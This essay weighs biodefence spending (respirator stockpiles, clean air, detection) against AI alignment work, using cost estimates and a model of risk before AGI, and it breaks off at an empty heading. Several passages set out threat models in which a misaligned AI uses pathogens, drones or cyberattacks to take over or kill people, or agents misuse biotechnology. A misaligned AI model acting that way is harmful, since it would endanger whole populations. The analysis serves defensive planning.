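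Snyder-Beattie says that the United States spends about $10 billion a year on missile defence, and that a mask for every American would be two orders of magnitude cheaper, or 1% of the cost in Wiblin's summary of the interview. Buying all the masks at once for $3.4 billion, or about $10 each, would take about a third of a year's missile defence spending. Spread over the masks' 20-year life, the cost is $170 million a year, or 1.7%, so the claim is roughly right on that basis. The share would be 1% at about $6 a mask, and 8.5% at today's price of $50. His $10 billion is a round number from a conversation, but even if it were twice the true figure, the masks would still cost much less per year than missile defence.

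Storing, delivering and fitting the masks would add to the expense, but Snyder-Beattie gives no figures for these. Suppose that, per worker, storage costs 25 cents a year, a spare set of filters costs $10, emergency delivery costs $10, and checking the fit and replacing masks that don't fit costs another $10. These invented amounts raise the total from $10 to $45 per worker, or $2.25 per year. For 50 million workers, the total is $2.25 billion, of which $1 billion would be spent only in an emergency.

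A government could easily afford that. The extra costs matter much more to a philanthropist, because the $1.25 billion needed before any emergency is about eight times what Coefficient Giving had reported committing to all of biosecurity in 2026. Esvelt's version costs even more. He estimates that buying and distributing equipment for a seventh of the population would cost less than $300 per person. If he means per worker, the total for the United States is up to about $15 billion.

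Disposable N95 masks are a worse buy than either number suggests. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the national stockpile held about 540 million in 2022, enough for only about ten days if 50 million workers each used one a day. Six months would take 9 billion masks, which would cost $4.5 billion to $9 billion at the prices in *The four pillars*. Reusable masks cost $10 each and their filters last about six months, so they could protect the same workers over that period for $500 million.

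### Whether people would be safe in them

A typical elastomeric respirator lets in about one particle in a hundred. Without an exhalation valve, it also filters what the wearer breathes out. If two people both wear one, each particle has to pass through two masks, so about one in 10,000 gets through. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop even measles, because a person can breathe out only so much virus.

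Esvelt's numbers suggest a smaller margin. He estimates, very roughly, that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units. A 10,000-fold reduction would leave one, which may be enough to infect. With better masks that each let through only one particle in 300, as some elastomeric masks do, about a tenth of a unit would remain.

Real protection also depends on keeping the mask on. Suppose a worker wears a mask with a protection factor of 100 for an eight-hour shift in contaminated air, but takes it off for five minutes. The worker inhales about as much contamination in those five minutes as in the rest of the shift, so the protection factor falls to about 50. If the mask is off for a tenth of the shift, the factor falls to about 9. Workers therefore need clean air nearby if they have to eat, drink or talk clearly.

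Snyder-Beattie says this kind of mask fits 90% of faces without training, which leaves 3 million of 30 million workers who need something else. Beards break the seal. Healthcare workers dislike the masks because they look frightening and muffle speech, and condensation builds up inside. He expects people to put up with these problems if infection means death. That is plausible, but he admits he has never worn one for a full working week.

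Others think the masks need more work first. *Elastomeric Respirators for COVID-19 and the Next* points out that manufacturers did not design current models mainly for hospitals or pandemics, but still recommends that governments stockpile improved ones. RAND also recommends stockpiling enough reusable respirators with filtered exhalation for the vital workforce. Stockpiling therefore has independent support, and the main thing missing is a trial in which thousands of ordinary workers wear the masks for weeks. Such a trial would cost a small fraction of what a national stockpile would, and could prevent a government from buying 50 million of the wrong model.

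Mirror bacteria would be harder to protect against with masks, because the danger would come from soil and dust as well as from other people, and there would often be no second mask at the source. Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a decent chance a factor of 100 would still be enough outdoors, and suggests adding improvised powered filters if it isn't.

### Clean air indoors

People who need masks outdoors still need a safe place to take them off to eat and sleep. Staying at home is mostly enough if a disease spreads only between people, but if it persists in the environment, the home has to keep it out. Hospitals already do this for patients without working immune systems by pumping filtered air into a room, so that air leaks out through the cracks instead of in.

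Nobody has shown how to provide high-grade air filtration in millions of ordinary buildings. Snyder-Beattie says about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter, and that household insulation might serve as filter material. He says both ideas work in theory and wants somebody to test them.

Another option is to fill rooms with a thin vapour of glycol, a fog-machine chemical that kills airborne microbes. American industry already makes enough of one kind of glycol to treat all industrial floor space and some homes. In studies from the 1940s, the vapour reduced airborne pathogens by a factor of about 10,000. But air moves through real buildings and carries the vapour away, so Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of about 30. The target for biohardening is a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, so filters would have to supply at least another factor of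 30. Researchers would also need to study how breathing glycol for months affects people.

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength so short that the outer layer of skin and the tear film over the eye absorb it before it reaches living cells. Microbes have no such layer, so it kills them. Esvelt reports that each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90% of airborne pathogens. One American exposure limit for skin is 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day, or about one millijoule a minute over eight hours. A lamp within that limit could therefore remove about 90% of the pathogens in the air every minute or two.

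That may be fast enough for a shared office, but not for two people talking face to face, where the virus can cross in seconds. Esvelt thinks conversation would need about 1 millijoule per second, sixty times as much. He suggests lights that brighten only when they detect speech, but the lamps available in 2022 couldn't do this.

The lamps were also expensive, at $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres in 2022. That is $1,000 to $2,000 per worker in an office with 10 square metres for each. Esvelt puts the economic losses from common infections at about $2,000 per worker per year, so the lamps would have to prevent between half and all of those losses to pay for themselves. Light-emitting diodes could be much cheaper, but he estimated that they would first have to become at least 50 times as efficient. Also, no trial had shown that far-UVC reduces infections among people, as opposed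 to killing microbes in a laboratory. For both reasons, funding safety studies and trials in buildings looks like better value than funding mass installation.

### Detection and medicines

A disease that spreads for years before causing symptoms could infect most people before they knew to wear masks. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it, though not through the air. Pathogen-agnostic detection looks for such diseases by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from healthy people, then searching for sequences that are unfamiliar or becoming more common. SecureBio runs the best-known American system.

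Snyder-Beattie expected that system, by the end of 2025, to be able to detect a new pathogen once about 1% of a population had been infected, which he called "not very good". The four pillars programme's target is 0.1%. If infections double every three days, detection at 1% gives about 17 days' warning before half the population is infected, and detection at 0.1% gives about 27. The extra ten days require roughly ten times as much sequencing. They would be valuable if a stockpile of masks were ready to ship, but much less so if factories still had to make the masks. If infections doubled every month instead, the same improvement would gain about 100 days.

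Esvelt estimated in 2022 that monitoring sewage at every American port of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global system at busy airports might cost only tens of millions. Snyder-Beattie's $100 million is between the two. He doesn't expect sequencing alone to contain an outbreak, and thinks more traditional methods are better for that.

The fourth pillar is the least developed, and Snyder-Beattie left it out of the budget. He hopes AI will eventually design several drugs against a new pathogen within days, but he says this is still something like science fiction and can't happen within two and a half years. Esvelt thinks governments shouldn't rely on medicines at all, because a skilled attacker could engineer a pathogen to evade any that are publicly known. More philanthropic money would probably change little here in the short run, since governments and companies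 already spend heavily on drug development.

### Does biology favour the defender?

Most people in the field have assumed that attackers have the advantage, and they do on cost. The United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after 2001. Snyder-Beattie estimates that an attacker might need only a thousandth or a ten-thousandth as much.

He argues that we should instead ask whether a defender who is willing to pay can succeed at all. For most of the nuclear age, no amount of spending could have stopped a large missile attack. But a pathogen can't get through a wall or a good filter, and it is so small that modest amounts of heat, light or chemicals destroy it. It also has to spread from person to person or place to place, which gives the defender many chances to block it. Better technology won't remove these weaknesses, so he thinks biology favours the defender "in the limit",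 when both sides have the best technology possible.

He extends this to medicines with what he calls the wrench hypothesis. Anything that copies itself must take in nutrients and has delicate working parts, so there should always be some molecule that jams it, as a wrench jams a machine. The defender also moves second and can use ten such molecules at once. He admits this is speculative. The human immune system is a fixed target, and 40 years of work have not produced an HIV vaccine.

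The argument about walls and filters is much stronger, because it relies on physics that people already use in hospitals and tanks. Masks for all Americans would still cost $3.4 billion, more than the smallpox vaccine did. But an attacker can't make them useless by switching to another virus, so the defender pays once instead of once per disease.

An attacker might still find a way around these defences. A commenter on *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* passes on a worry about "pandemic Maginot lines", named after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. A country could buy 50 million masks and still fail to protect itself because nobody noticed the disease in time. The commenter also says good defences might push attackers towards other weapons, but thinks this would usually reduce the total risk. Chemical weapons, for instance,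 don't spread from one victim to the next.

Even if the defender wins in the long run, there will be years before that when dangerous pathogens are possible but the defences aren't yet in place. Snyder-Beattie calls these years a window of vulnerability. His argument gives reason to think the window can close, and the case for spending now depends on how much sooner the money would close it.

### Could the plan halve the risk?

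According to 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie's team thinks the plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. The team has published no model behind that number. Snyder-Beattie believes that 95% of the risk comes from attacks on human bodies. If that is right, and there is an 80% chance that somebody builds the defences, an 80% chance that people use them in time, and an 80% chance that they then work, the plan would remove about 49% of the risk (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). So "at least half" requires slightly more than 80% confidence in each of the three steps. With 60% confidence in each, the plan would remove about a fifth of the risk.

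Snyder-Beattie acknowledges that the plan could fail. People might make mistakes with untested equipment. A hostile AI might combine pathogens with drones and cyberattacks, and a state might use pathogens after a nuclear strike. The plan also assumes that somebody stops the attacker after the first release. These cases matter because he thinks most existential biorisk is indirect, where the disease doesn't kill everyone but leaves humanity unable to recover or helps an AI take over.

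Still, the plan doesn't have to work that well to be good value. On his estimate that the existential risk from biology is 1 to 3%, removing a fifth of it would save 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. If AI risk is 25%, the middle of Cotra's range, $1 billion of AI safety spending would have to remove about 1/125 to 1/42 of that risk to match it. Coefficient Giving forecasts spending roughly $1 billion on AI grants in a year, and nobody knows whether a year of grants achieves that much. A reader who accepts the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens would value the biodefence plan 100 to 300 times less on this measure, though it would still protect people against less extreme pandemics.

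The first few million dollars may do much more per dollar than the average. In August 2025, nobody was working full-time on the glycol supply chain or on improvised filters, and Snyder-Beattie thought each deserved at least one person. If the ideas fail in testing, finding that out will have cost a funder a few salaries.

### Why Snyder-Beattie chose biology

Snyder-Beattie used to work at an Oxford institute that studied existential risks, where almost everyone focused on AI. Many people elsewhere worked on biosecurity, but very few thought about the worst cases. He chose the field because he considered it extremely neglected, very tractable, and at least a tenth as important as AI.

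The last part holds only at the top of his range. He compared a 30% risk from AI with his estimate of 1 to 3% for biology, which makes AI 10 to 30 times as dangerous. He also estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on the worst cases, but a member of his team later counted about 160.

He also likes that the work is concrete, because an engineer can measure whether a filter lets fewer particles through. Like Cotra, he finds results harder to judge in AI. He thinks that effective altruists crowd into whatever seems most important and forget to ask whether they can achieve anything there. When Wiblin asked whether he might be biased towards his own field, he said, "Possibly." He was recruiting at the time. He also conceded that technical AI safety has become more tractable over the past decade.

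### What could be ready before AGI

Before AGI, lead times matter as much as prices. Respirators for essential workers are the part of the programme most likely to be ready within two years, because the design exists, silicone is cheap, and the work is mostly manufacturing and logistics. Somewhat better detection is also feasible in that time, as is a tested guide to protecting buildings, if the methods work.

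The end-of-2027 deadline for 30 million respirators still looks hard to meet. It is about a year away, and at $10 each, the $150 million that Coefficient Giving had reported for all of biosecurity in 2026 would buy only half of them. Meeting the deadline would take a government or several large donors.

Five years might be enough to extend masks to whole populations, build a detection network across many countries, and finish the safety studies and trials in buildings that far-UVC needs. Putting cheap far-UVC lamps in most shared buildings seems more like a ten-year project. So does learning to design medicines within days, though faster AI progress could shorten that. These estimates are rough because Snyder-Beattie sets dates only for the first three pillars.

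Lead times also change the respirator calculation. If masks reach warehouses in 2028 and AGI arrives in 2032, as Metaculus forecasters expect, only four of their 20 years fall before AGI. A $10 mask then costs $2.50 per person for each year of protection before AGI, instead of 50 cents. If AGI arrives in 2029, it costs $10. Even that is cheap for somebody who might otherwise have to choose between avoiding infection and keeping a power station running. The same calculation is much less favourable to far-UVC. A lamp network that takes ten years to build provides no protection before AGI on the Metaculus forecast, and about 14 years of it if AGI arrives in 2050.

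A funder who mainly cares about the period before AGI should therefore put masks and building tests first. The case for the slower work depends on its value after AGI, or on the chance that AGI comes late.

### Should governments pay?

The obvious objection to philanthropic spending is that protecting citizens from attack is a government's job. Governments have far more money, and they benefit directly when power stations keep running. Esvelt thinks governments may be the only buyers who can afford enough equipment for whole populations, and Snyder-Beattie agrees that ideally they would buy it. Donors who buy the stockpile first might also end up paying for what governments would otherwise have bought.

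Their record gives little reason to wait, though. In his interview, Snyder-Beattie said he knew of only one large government order for these masks, from the US Department of Defense. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many American states have begun throwing away the equipment they bought in 2020 as it expires and the reasons for storing it get less attention. A pandemic stockpile is easy to cut because it goes unused in almost every year.

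The usual reply is that donors can show that the technology works and governments can then buy it. Donors could pay for wearing trials, building tests and the manufacturing work that lowers the price. If that work cut the price from $50 to $10, a government that bought 50 million masks would save $2 billion. This is a good use of philanthropic money because it makes public spending easier to justify rather than replacing it. The job isn't entirely one for philanthropy, however, since the US government had already paid for much of the research behind the mask Snyder-Beattie showed in his interview.

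Good results also don't guarantee that officials will buy masks. If they don't, Snyder-Beattie says, a group of donors could buy them for critical workers, or one donor could buy enough for a small country such as Norway for $50 million. His phrase "no more pandemics in Norway" overstates the benefit, because people would still have to get the masks in time and wear them, but the price is about right for 5.6 million people.

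After laboratory tests, a cheaper next step than a national stockpile would be to give a million masks to nurses, water engineers and power-station staff. At $10 each, the masks would cost $10 million, plus delivery. Distributing them would test the factories, the delivery and the fit on real faces, and the workers would keep their masks even if no government bought more.

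## The argument that aligned AI will solve biological risk later

Many people in AI safety expect AGI well before a good respirator stockpiled today would expire, which may take 20 years. Some of them therefore think most biosecurity spending is a poor use of money. They expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They think an aligned superintelligence would remove most biological risk by spotting new pathogens early, designing medicines within days and helping governments stop attackers. If it were misaligned, they expect it would take control or kill everyone regardless of any biosecurity preparations. They conclude that funders and researchers should prioritize alignment.

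The argument that aligned AI will solve biological risk later is stronger than the claim that AI is the bigger risk. Someone who believes this argument can accept that biosecurity is neglected, cheap to improve and important today, and still think that any improvement will stop mattering within a few years. Ratios of budgets or staff don't rebut the argument, because they don't measure how long a defence stays useful.

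A looser argument is that AI will change the world so much that any plan made today will soon be obsolete, so donors should save their money until things settle down. This is much less convincing, partly because it counts equally against today's AI safety work, which may not apply to very different future systems. If donors wait, a field of about 160 full-time workers would lose most of them after a few years, leaving few experts to restart it. People have also overestimated how completely a technology would transform the world. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy still mattered after the atomic bomb.

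### Bostrom's ordering argument

The idea that superintelligence could deal with other dangers is more than twenty years old. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) applied it to nanotechnology. He thought people will probably build superintelligence eventually if it is possible, so humanity will have to face its risks at some point. If it comes first and goes well, it can help control nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it without that help and then survive superintelligence too. He concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, seemed to minimise the overall risk. Suppose each technology carries a 10% chance of disaster and a good superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology completely. The total risk is then 19% if nanotechnology comes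 first and 10% if superintelligence does.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a certain condition. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2040 than by 2030. A step risk comes from making a transition, and a faster transition doesn't necessarily reduce it. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

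Biological risk before AGI is mostly a state risk, meaning it continues for as long as we stay in our current situation, so a high level of it is a reason to hurry. Building superintelligence is a step risk, which comes from the transition itself, and a high level of that is a reason to prepare first. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says he thought the state risks were low compared with the step risk from AI, and that this was a big part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware was undesirable. He was therefore more cautious about speed in the book than in his 2003 paper.

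The summary also describes an objection by Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, the supposed obstacle that stops nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. If the obstacle still lies ahead of us, staying in our present state may be more dangerous than Bostrom believed. But nobody knows whether it does, or whether it has anything to do with pathogens, so the objection is weak evidence for spending more on either field.

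A bigger problem with the ordering argument is that it treats superintelligence and the other dangerous technology as separate inventions, one of which arrives first. AI already speeds up biology, and the systems that come shortly before superintelligence will probably speed it up much more. Humanity may not be able to get superintelligence first, because the last steps towards it could create the biological danger.

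### A model of the years before AGI

Let *h* be the annual chance of an existential biological catastrophe, *T* the number of years until AGI, and *a* the chance that AGI goes well. To give the counterview its best case, assume that biological risk ends when AGI arrives and that biosecurity makes no difference if AGI goes badly. The chance of a good outcome is then

*a* × exp(−*hT*)

where exp(−*hT*) is the chance of getting through *T* years without a biological catastrophe.

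If biosecurity work cuts *h* by a small amount Δ*h*, the chance of a good outcome rises by *a* × *T* × Δ*h* × exp(−*hT*). If alignment work raises *a* by Δ*a*, the chance rises by Δ*a* × exp(−*hT*). These gains are equal when

Δ*a* = *a* × *T* × Δ*h*

Suppose *a* is 0.75, so AI risk is 25%, and *h* is 0.05%. Halving *h* removes 0.025 percentage points of risk a year. If AGI is five years away, this does as much good as raising *a* by 0.09 percentage points, a relative reduction in AI risk of about 0.4%. If AGI is 20 years away, it does as much good as a relative reduction of about 1.5%.

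AI safety spending has to beat these small percentages for the counterview to be right. Snyder-Beattie's team thinks it could at least halve the worst biological risks for less than $1 billion. If that is correct and the defences work from the first day, $1 billion of AI safety spending would have to remove more than 1/270 of AI risk to do more good over five years, or more than 1/67 over twenty. Many people who fund AI safety probably believe their money can beat the five-year figure, but it is much harder to be confident of beating the twenty-year figure.

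Under the formula, biosecurity loses all its value only if *T* or *a* is zero, meaning that AGI is already here or certain to go badly. A more moderate defender of the counterview might say only that AI removes 50 to 90% of the value of other work, and the formula can produce losses of that size. Suppose a mask would last 20 years and AGI arrives in five. The mask loses three-quarters of its useful life, and a quarter of what remains is lost to the chance that AGI goes badly, for a total loss of about 81%. If AGI takes 20 years, the loss is only 25%.

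Because biosecurity's value is almost proportional to *T*, a funder who is unsure when AGI will arrive should use the average of the possible intervals, weighted by probability, not the most likely one. If there is a 75% chance that AGI arrives in two years and a 25% chance that it takes thirty, the average is nine years. Halving *h* is then worth about 0.7% of AI risk, more than four times its value if AGI were certain to arrive in two years.

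The size of *h* matters more than any of this. Snyder-Beattie's risk estimate of 1 to 3% already allows for short timelines. If all of that risk falls before AGI, halving it would be worth as much as cutting AI risk by 1.5 to 4.5%. The tournament superforecasters put the chance that engineered pathogens cause extinction by 2100 at 0.01%. If they are right, halving the risk from a five-year period would be worth only as much as cutting AI risk by about 0.001%. A funder who accepts their estimate would prefer AI safety even without the counterview, at least for preventing extinction.

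(The model counts only survival, so it leaves out Eli Lifland's point that work on AI might also make a good future better.)

### If the annual risk rises

The calculation so far holds *h* constant, which favors the counterview if AI makes biology more dangerous every year. When *h* changes, the total risk over the interval replaces *hT*. With *a* at 0.75, halving that total is worth as much as reducing AI risk by a fraction equal to about 1.5 times the total.

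| Annual biological risk | Total over 5 years | Equivalent cut in AI risk | Total over 20 years | Equivalent cut in AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.4% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Doubles after every five years | 0.25% | 0.4% | 3.75% | 5.6% |
| Doubles every year until it reaches 0.8% | 1.55% | 2.3% | 13.55% | 20% |

In the last row, five years of rapidly rising risk matter more than twenty years of constant risk. When risk is rising, more of it also comes late in the interval. Defences that take two years to build miss 40% of the risk in a five-year interval if the risk is constant, but only about 10% if it doubles every year. Short timelines are therefore a weaker objection to biodefence if AI progress also makes the pathogens more likely.

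The model also assumes that biological risk ends on the day AGI arrives, but it may rise instead. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they think this would significantly raise the annual risk of a global catastrophe for many years. Suppose biological risk is 0.05% a year for the five years before AGI, then 0.5% a year for three more years until people can use AI to contain it. The total risk is 1.75%, and halving it is worth about 2.6% of AI risk instead of 0.4%. Most of that benefit comes after AGI, when the counterview assumes masks are no longer needed.

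### Would misaligned AI make biodefence pointless?

A stockpile of respirators is unlikely to stop a superintelligence that is trying to kill everyone and can outthink all of humanity, but a weaker misaligned system might still fail. A research team writing in Scientific American concluded that an AI would need four separate capabilities to cause human extinction and would fail if it lacked any of them. That makes it less likely that every misaligned AI is unstoppable.

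Some people object that blocking one route is no use because humanity is vulnerable in so many ways. That is a good objection if the AI is vastly more capable than we are, but a system with limited time and few machines might depend heavily on pathogens. Suppose 5% of AI risk comes from systems that depend on pathogens, and biodefence would stop a fifth of them. Biodefence would then remove 1% of AI risk, more than the 0.4% it was worth over five years in the first calculation. Both inputs are invented, but biodefence would not have to achieve much against misaligned AI to change the answer.

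### Should developers hurry to escape biological risk?

Some people argue that developers should build aligned superintelligence quickly because it would end biological risk, which makes every year without it dangerous. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) disputes this conclusion. The paper argues that nobody yet knows enough to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that humanity will probably learn how within a hundred years even without AI. If AI fits a century of science into a decade, that knowledge would probably arrive by 2036.

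Like Tyler John, the author expects people to get around developers' safeguards. But the author's main concern is that biology as a whole is advancing, which would remain a problem even if models refused every dangerous request. A malicious scientist can use what everyone else has learned without asking a chatbot for anything forbidden.

Experience with other technologies gives some support to the worry about surprises. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a 1954 American bomb test that yielded 15 megatons when the designers had expected 6. If experts can be that wrong about a bomb they designed, biologists may not recognise every dangerous discovery in advance.

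Faster science doesn't necessarily increase the total risk, though. A risk of 0.05% a year for a hundred years adds up to 5%, as does 0.5% a year for ten years. The author accepts that AI scientists might be safer than human ones for the same amount of research. Acceleration is worse mainly because regulators, builders and public health officials get a tenth of the time to respond to the same discoveries. As one commenter pointed out, the argument therefore depends on how much AI speeds up the defenders.

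The author considers the balance between attack and defence irrelevant, because going from no ability to some ability raises the risk whichever side has the advantage. The risk does rise either way, but a funder also needs to know by how much, and good defences would keep the increase small. Another commenter thinks some governments may already have had the ability for decades but had no use for a weapon that would kill their own people. If so, the main danger from AI is that it gives the ability to small groups, a few of which might want to use it.

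The author also thinks that AI can eliminate the risk only by taking control of all science, which would leave people with little control over their own future. But a society with masks, clean air, early detection and competent police could accept a small remaining risk, as it already does with nuclear weapons. This weakens the claim that safety requires total control, but it also weakens the argument for leaving biological risk to aligned AI, because someone still has to provide those defences.

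The author's most useful point is that shortening the period between AI that can speed up biology and AI that can contain the results reduces biological risk but leaves less time to solve alignment. Suppose biological risk during this period is 0.5% a year. Shortening the period from five years to one removes two percentage points of risk, which offsets a 1.5-point fall in *a* when *a* is 0.75. Rushing therefore does net harm if it raises AI risk from 25% to above 26.5%. At the constant 0.05% a year, an extra year before AGI is worthwhile if it lowers AI risk by more than about 0.04 points. Even an unproductive year of alignment research could plausibly do that, so biological risk is a poor reason to hurry unless *h* is very high or alignment researchers can't use the extra time.

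*Superintelligence 27* notes that people who care mainly about those alive today have a different reason to hurry, because advanced technology might save those people from dying. About 60 million people die every year, mostly from ordinary causes. An existential biological risk of 0.05% a year amounts to about 4 million expected deaths a year. If superintelligence could end ageing and disease, preventing those 60 million deaths would be a much stronger reason for speed than reducing the biological risk.

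### Steering AI towards defence

One commenter agreed with most of the post but said it treats AI progress as if the only choice were how fast to develop AI. The commenter argued that developers could also steer AI towards defence, by collecting data that helps it recognise outbreaks, training it on defensive problems, and giving governments tools to notice dangerous research early. They didn't expect this to hold off the risk forever but thought it could do so for a long time. They also worried that such monitoring could become oppressive, so they wanted narrow systems that outsiders can verify and that somebody has the power to restrain.

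This is a good reply to the claim that AI must make biology worse first, but it isn't enough to support the counterview, because somebody still has to choose the defensive projects, pay for them and get people to use the results before superintelligence arrives. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the American think tank IFP, similarly warns that AI "doesn't automatically solve the most important problems first". The order in which people develop AI's capabilities can matter as much as which capabilities they develop.

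Computer security shows how steering could work. A commenter on the 2026 post said Anthropic's Mythos could both exploit and fix security flaws, so a company with even a short lead could fix them before attackers found them. Another commenter thought biology would be harder, because defenders may have to protect crops and whole ecosystems as well as people. Installing filters in a million buildings also takes much longer than sending a software update.

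The same commenter suspected that many people who raise biological risk mainly want AI stopped for other reasons. He compared their argument to demanding a ban on the internet in 1995 because it would help people do dangerous biology. He guessed that the internet has at least quadrupled that risk, yet few people think a ban would have been wise. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that an increase in biological risk is enough reason to stop a technology. But it doesn't show that building AI faster would reduce the risk, and anyone who wants to justify hurrying has to show that.

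### Would people use aligned AI for defence?

Some developers or users of an aligned AI may want weapons. Soviet weapons scientists, for example, would have been more productive with such an AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that an engineered pathogen could be a tool for blackmail, especially for groups reckless enough to make the threat believable. A government that cares about its own citizens can't credibly threaten to start a pandemic that would kill them, so this use of AI would favour the worst groups.

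It is also unclear who will have access to superintelligence, and alignment research alone doesn't determine this. Access could be limited to a few company leaders or one government, or nearly everyone could have it. If everyone has it, attackers do too, and safety depends on whether defence is easier than attack. If only a government has it, citizens have to trust that government with enormous power.

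Still, this assumption is one of the more believable parts of the counterview. Almost nobody wants to die in a pandemic, and no industry profits from one in the way that meat companies profit from factory farming. Once good AI is widely available, many users will ask it for medicines and better detection. The assumption fails mainly if governments in an arms race use their best AI for weapons and keep any defences secret, or if governments don't act on good advice.

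### Could factories and governments keep pace?

A superintelligence could quickly design an excellent mask, but factories would still have to make hundreds of millions of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think robots could eventually let industrial output double every few years, or even every few months. But people would have to help build the first advanced robots, so growth would start fairly gradually.

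Suppose factories start making masks at a rate of 50 million a year when AGI arrives, and the rate doubles at the end of each year. Making one for each of 340 million Americans would take about three years. If the rate doubled every three months instead, it would take about 15 months. Either wait could be too long if the most dangerous period begins just before or just after AGI. A stockpile bought earlier would protect people until production caught up, so it could be worth having even if later masks are far better.

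Medicines may also take longer to develop than this argument implies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields where AI can work by reasoning or simulation, and slower progress in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments, such as drug development. Attackers may need experiments too, so this doesn't clearly favour them, but they don't have to prove that a product is safe.

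AI will probably speed up governments less than factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century with the same technological progress, but with people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Wars, treaties and elections would still have happened, but with far less thought behind each decision. They also point out that officials in sensitive American and British government jobs could not easily use the best AI models in 2025. Better advice won't help if ministers aren't allowed to ask for it or prefer to listen to loyal friends.

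A commenter on the 2026 post thinks the United States is less prepared for a pandemic now than before COVID-19, because voters turned against the response and health authorities lost trust and funding. This is one person's judgement, though it fits with states throwing away their expired equipment. The country had effective vaccines within a year but still came out of the pandemic less willing to prepare for another, so its main problem was not a lack of scientific intelligence.

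### What can wait for later AI

Some biosecurity work can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is true of searching for new drugs by hand, because if AI soon does this much better, today's work helps only until then. But they think people should prepare now for problems that arise before superintelligence can help, and for those that people can solve only if they start early. They suggest that highly destructive technologies could be among the problems that arise too soon, and name protective equipment, far-UVC light and pathogen detection as defences to deploy as soon as possible.

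Their test is more useful for choosing between biosecurity projects than for choosing between whole fields. Designing medicines for hypothetical future pathogens and writing better software to analyse genetic sequences are easy to leave to later AI. Collecting the sewage samples is harder to leave until then, because it takes equipment, permission and years of ordinary results to show what is unusual. Early data could also let AI help sooner, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider valuable in itself. Laws on screening synthetic DNA take time to pass, respirators need factories and warehouses, and safety studies of far-UVC need months of real exposure that even very capable AI could not shorten.

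The argument that AI will solve the problem later also applies to much alignment research. If AI systems will soon do most of that research, some of today's experiments are as easy to postpone as drug discovery, and the best reason to run them now is that researchers need the results before they can trust those systems. Someone who makes this argument about biosecurity should also ask whether each alignment project can wait. Work that has to happen before AGI may still be more common in alignment, but that doesn't make every alignment project more urgent than every biosecurity one.

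### A pandemic that humanity survives

The model leaves out pandemics that fall short of an existential catastrophe, but these could still make the AI transition go worse. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people could leave governments poorer, angrier and less willing to cooperate. AI companies might lose the staff who test their systems, and countries that blamed each other for the outbreak would find it harder to agree on limits for AI.

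Suppose the annual chance of such a pandemic is 0.2%, and that it would lower the chance of AGI going well from 75% to 65%. Halving the pandemic risk over five years would then be worth as much as removing about 0.2% of AI risk. The direct benefit of biosecurity, preventing existential catastrophes, is worth 0.4%, so this indirect benefit increases its value by about half. If the pandemic did twice as much damage to the chance that AGI goes well, the indirect benefit would be slightly larger than the direct one.

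The effect could also go the other way, because a severe pandemic might close chip factories and data centres and delay AGI by several years. That would give alignment researchers more time if they could still work. A pandemic might also persuade governments to take rare disasters more seriously, although COVID-19 mostly failed to do that. A damaged world seems more likely to handle AI badly than well, but nobody has good evidence on how much worse.

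## Work that lowers both risks: Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals

Some projects might lower the risks from both AI and biology, and a funder who could spend a whole budget on them would not have to choose between the fields. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team asked for several such projects in its 2026 call for proposals. In the EA Forum announcement of the call, Coefficient Giving writes that AI may raise existential risk through biology in two ways: it could make it easier for bad actors to develop new weapons, and very capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to do harm. The call therefore offers money for keeping powerful biological weapons from "terrorists, states, or AI agents".

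### What the call asked for

Coefficient Giving took applications in four categories until 11 May. Under "transmission suppression", it wanted equipment that greatly reduces the number of germs people breathe in. It suggested practical projects, such as testing whether household textiles can replace the filters in a home-made air cleaner. A second category, technical safeguards and governance, mostly concerns AI's use in biology. The other two are policy work, such as campaigns for respirator stockpiles, and field-building, such as a scheme to match co-founders of new organisations.

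The call only partly follows the four pillars plan. Masks and clean air are core priorities, but detection by sequencing, far-UVC lamps and pathogen-agnostic medicines are not, and the team warned that it was much less likely to fund them. The team did want people to press governments to keep paying for detection, so it may think governments should be the main funders of that work.

Anyone, including individuals and companies, could apply with an outline of at most 500 words. The team especially wanted applicants who would judge themselves by a concrete, real-world result. It had noticed that people with exciting proposals are often too slow to ask for money, which fits the other accounts that the field has too few founders.

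The team aimed to respond to all applicants by the end of June and expected a full investigation to take another month or two. It doesn't seem to have published the number of applications or a list of grants. Coefficient Giving has reported more than $150 million of biosecurity grants in 2026 but hasn't said how much came from the call. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the call brought in new people or mostly led to more funding for groups the team already knew.

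### Masks against a misaligned AI

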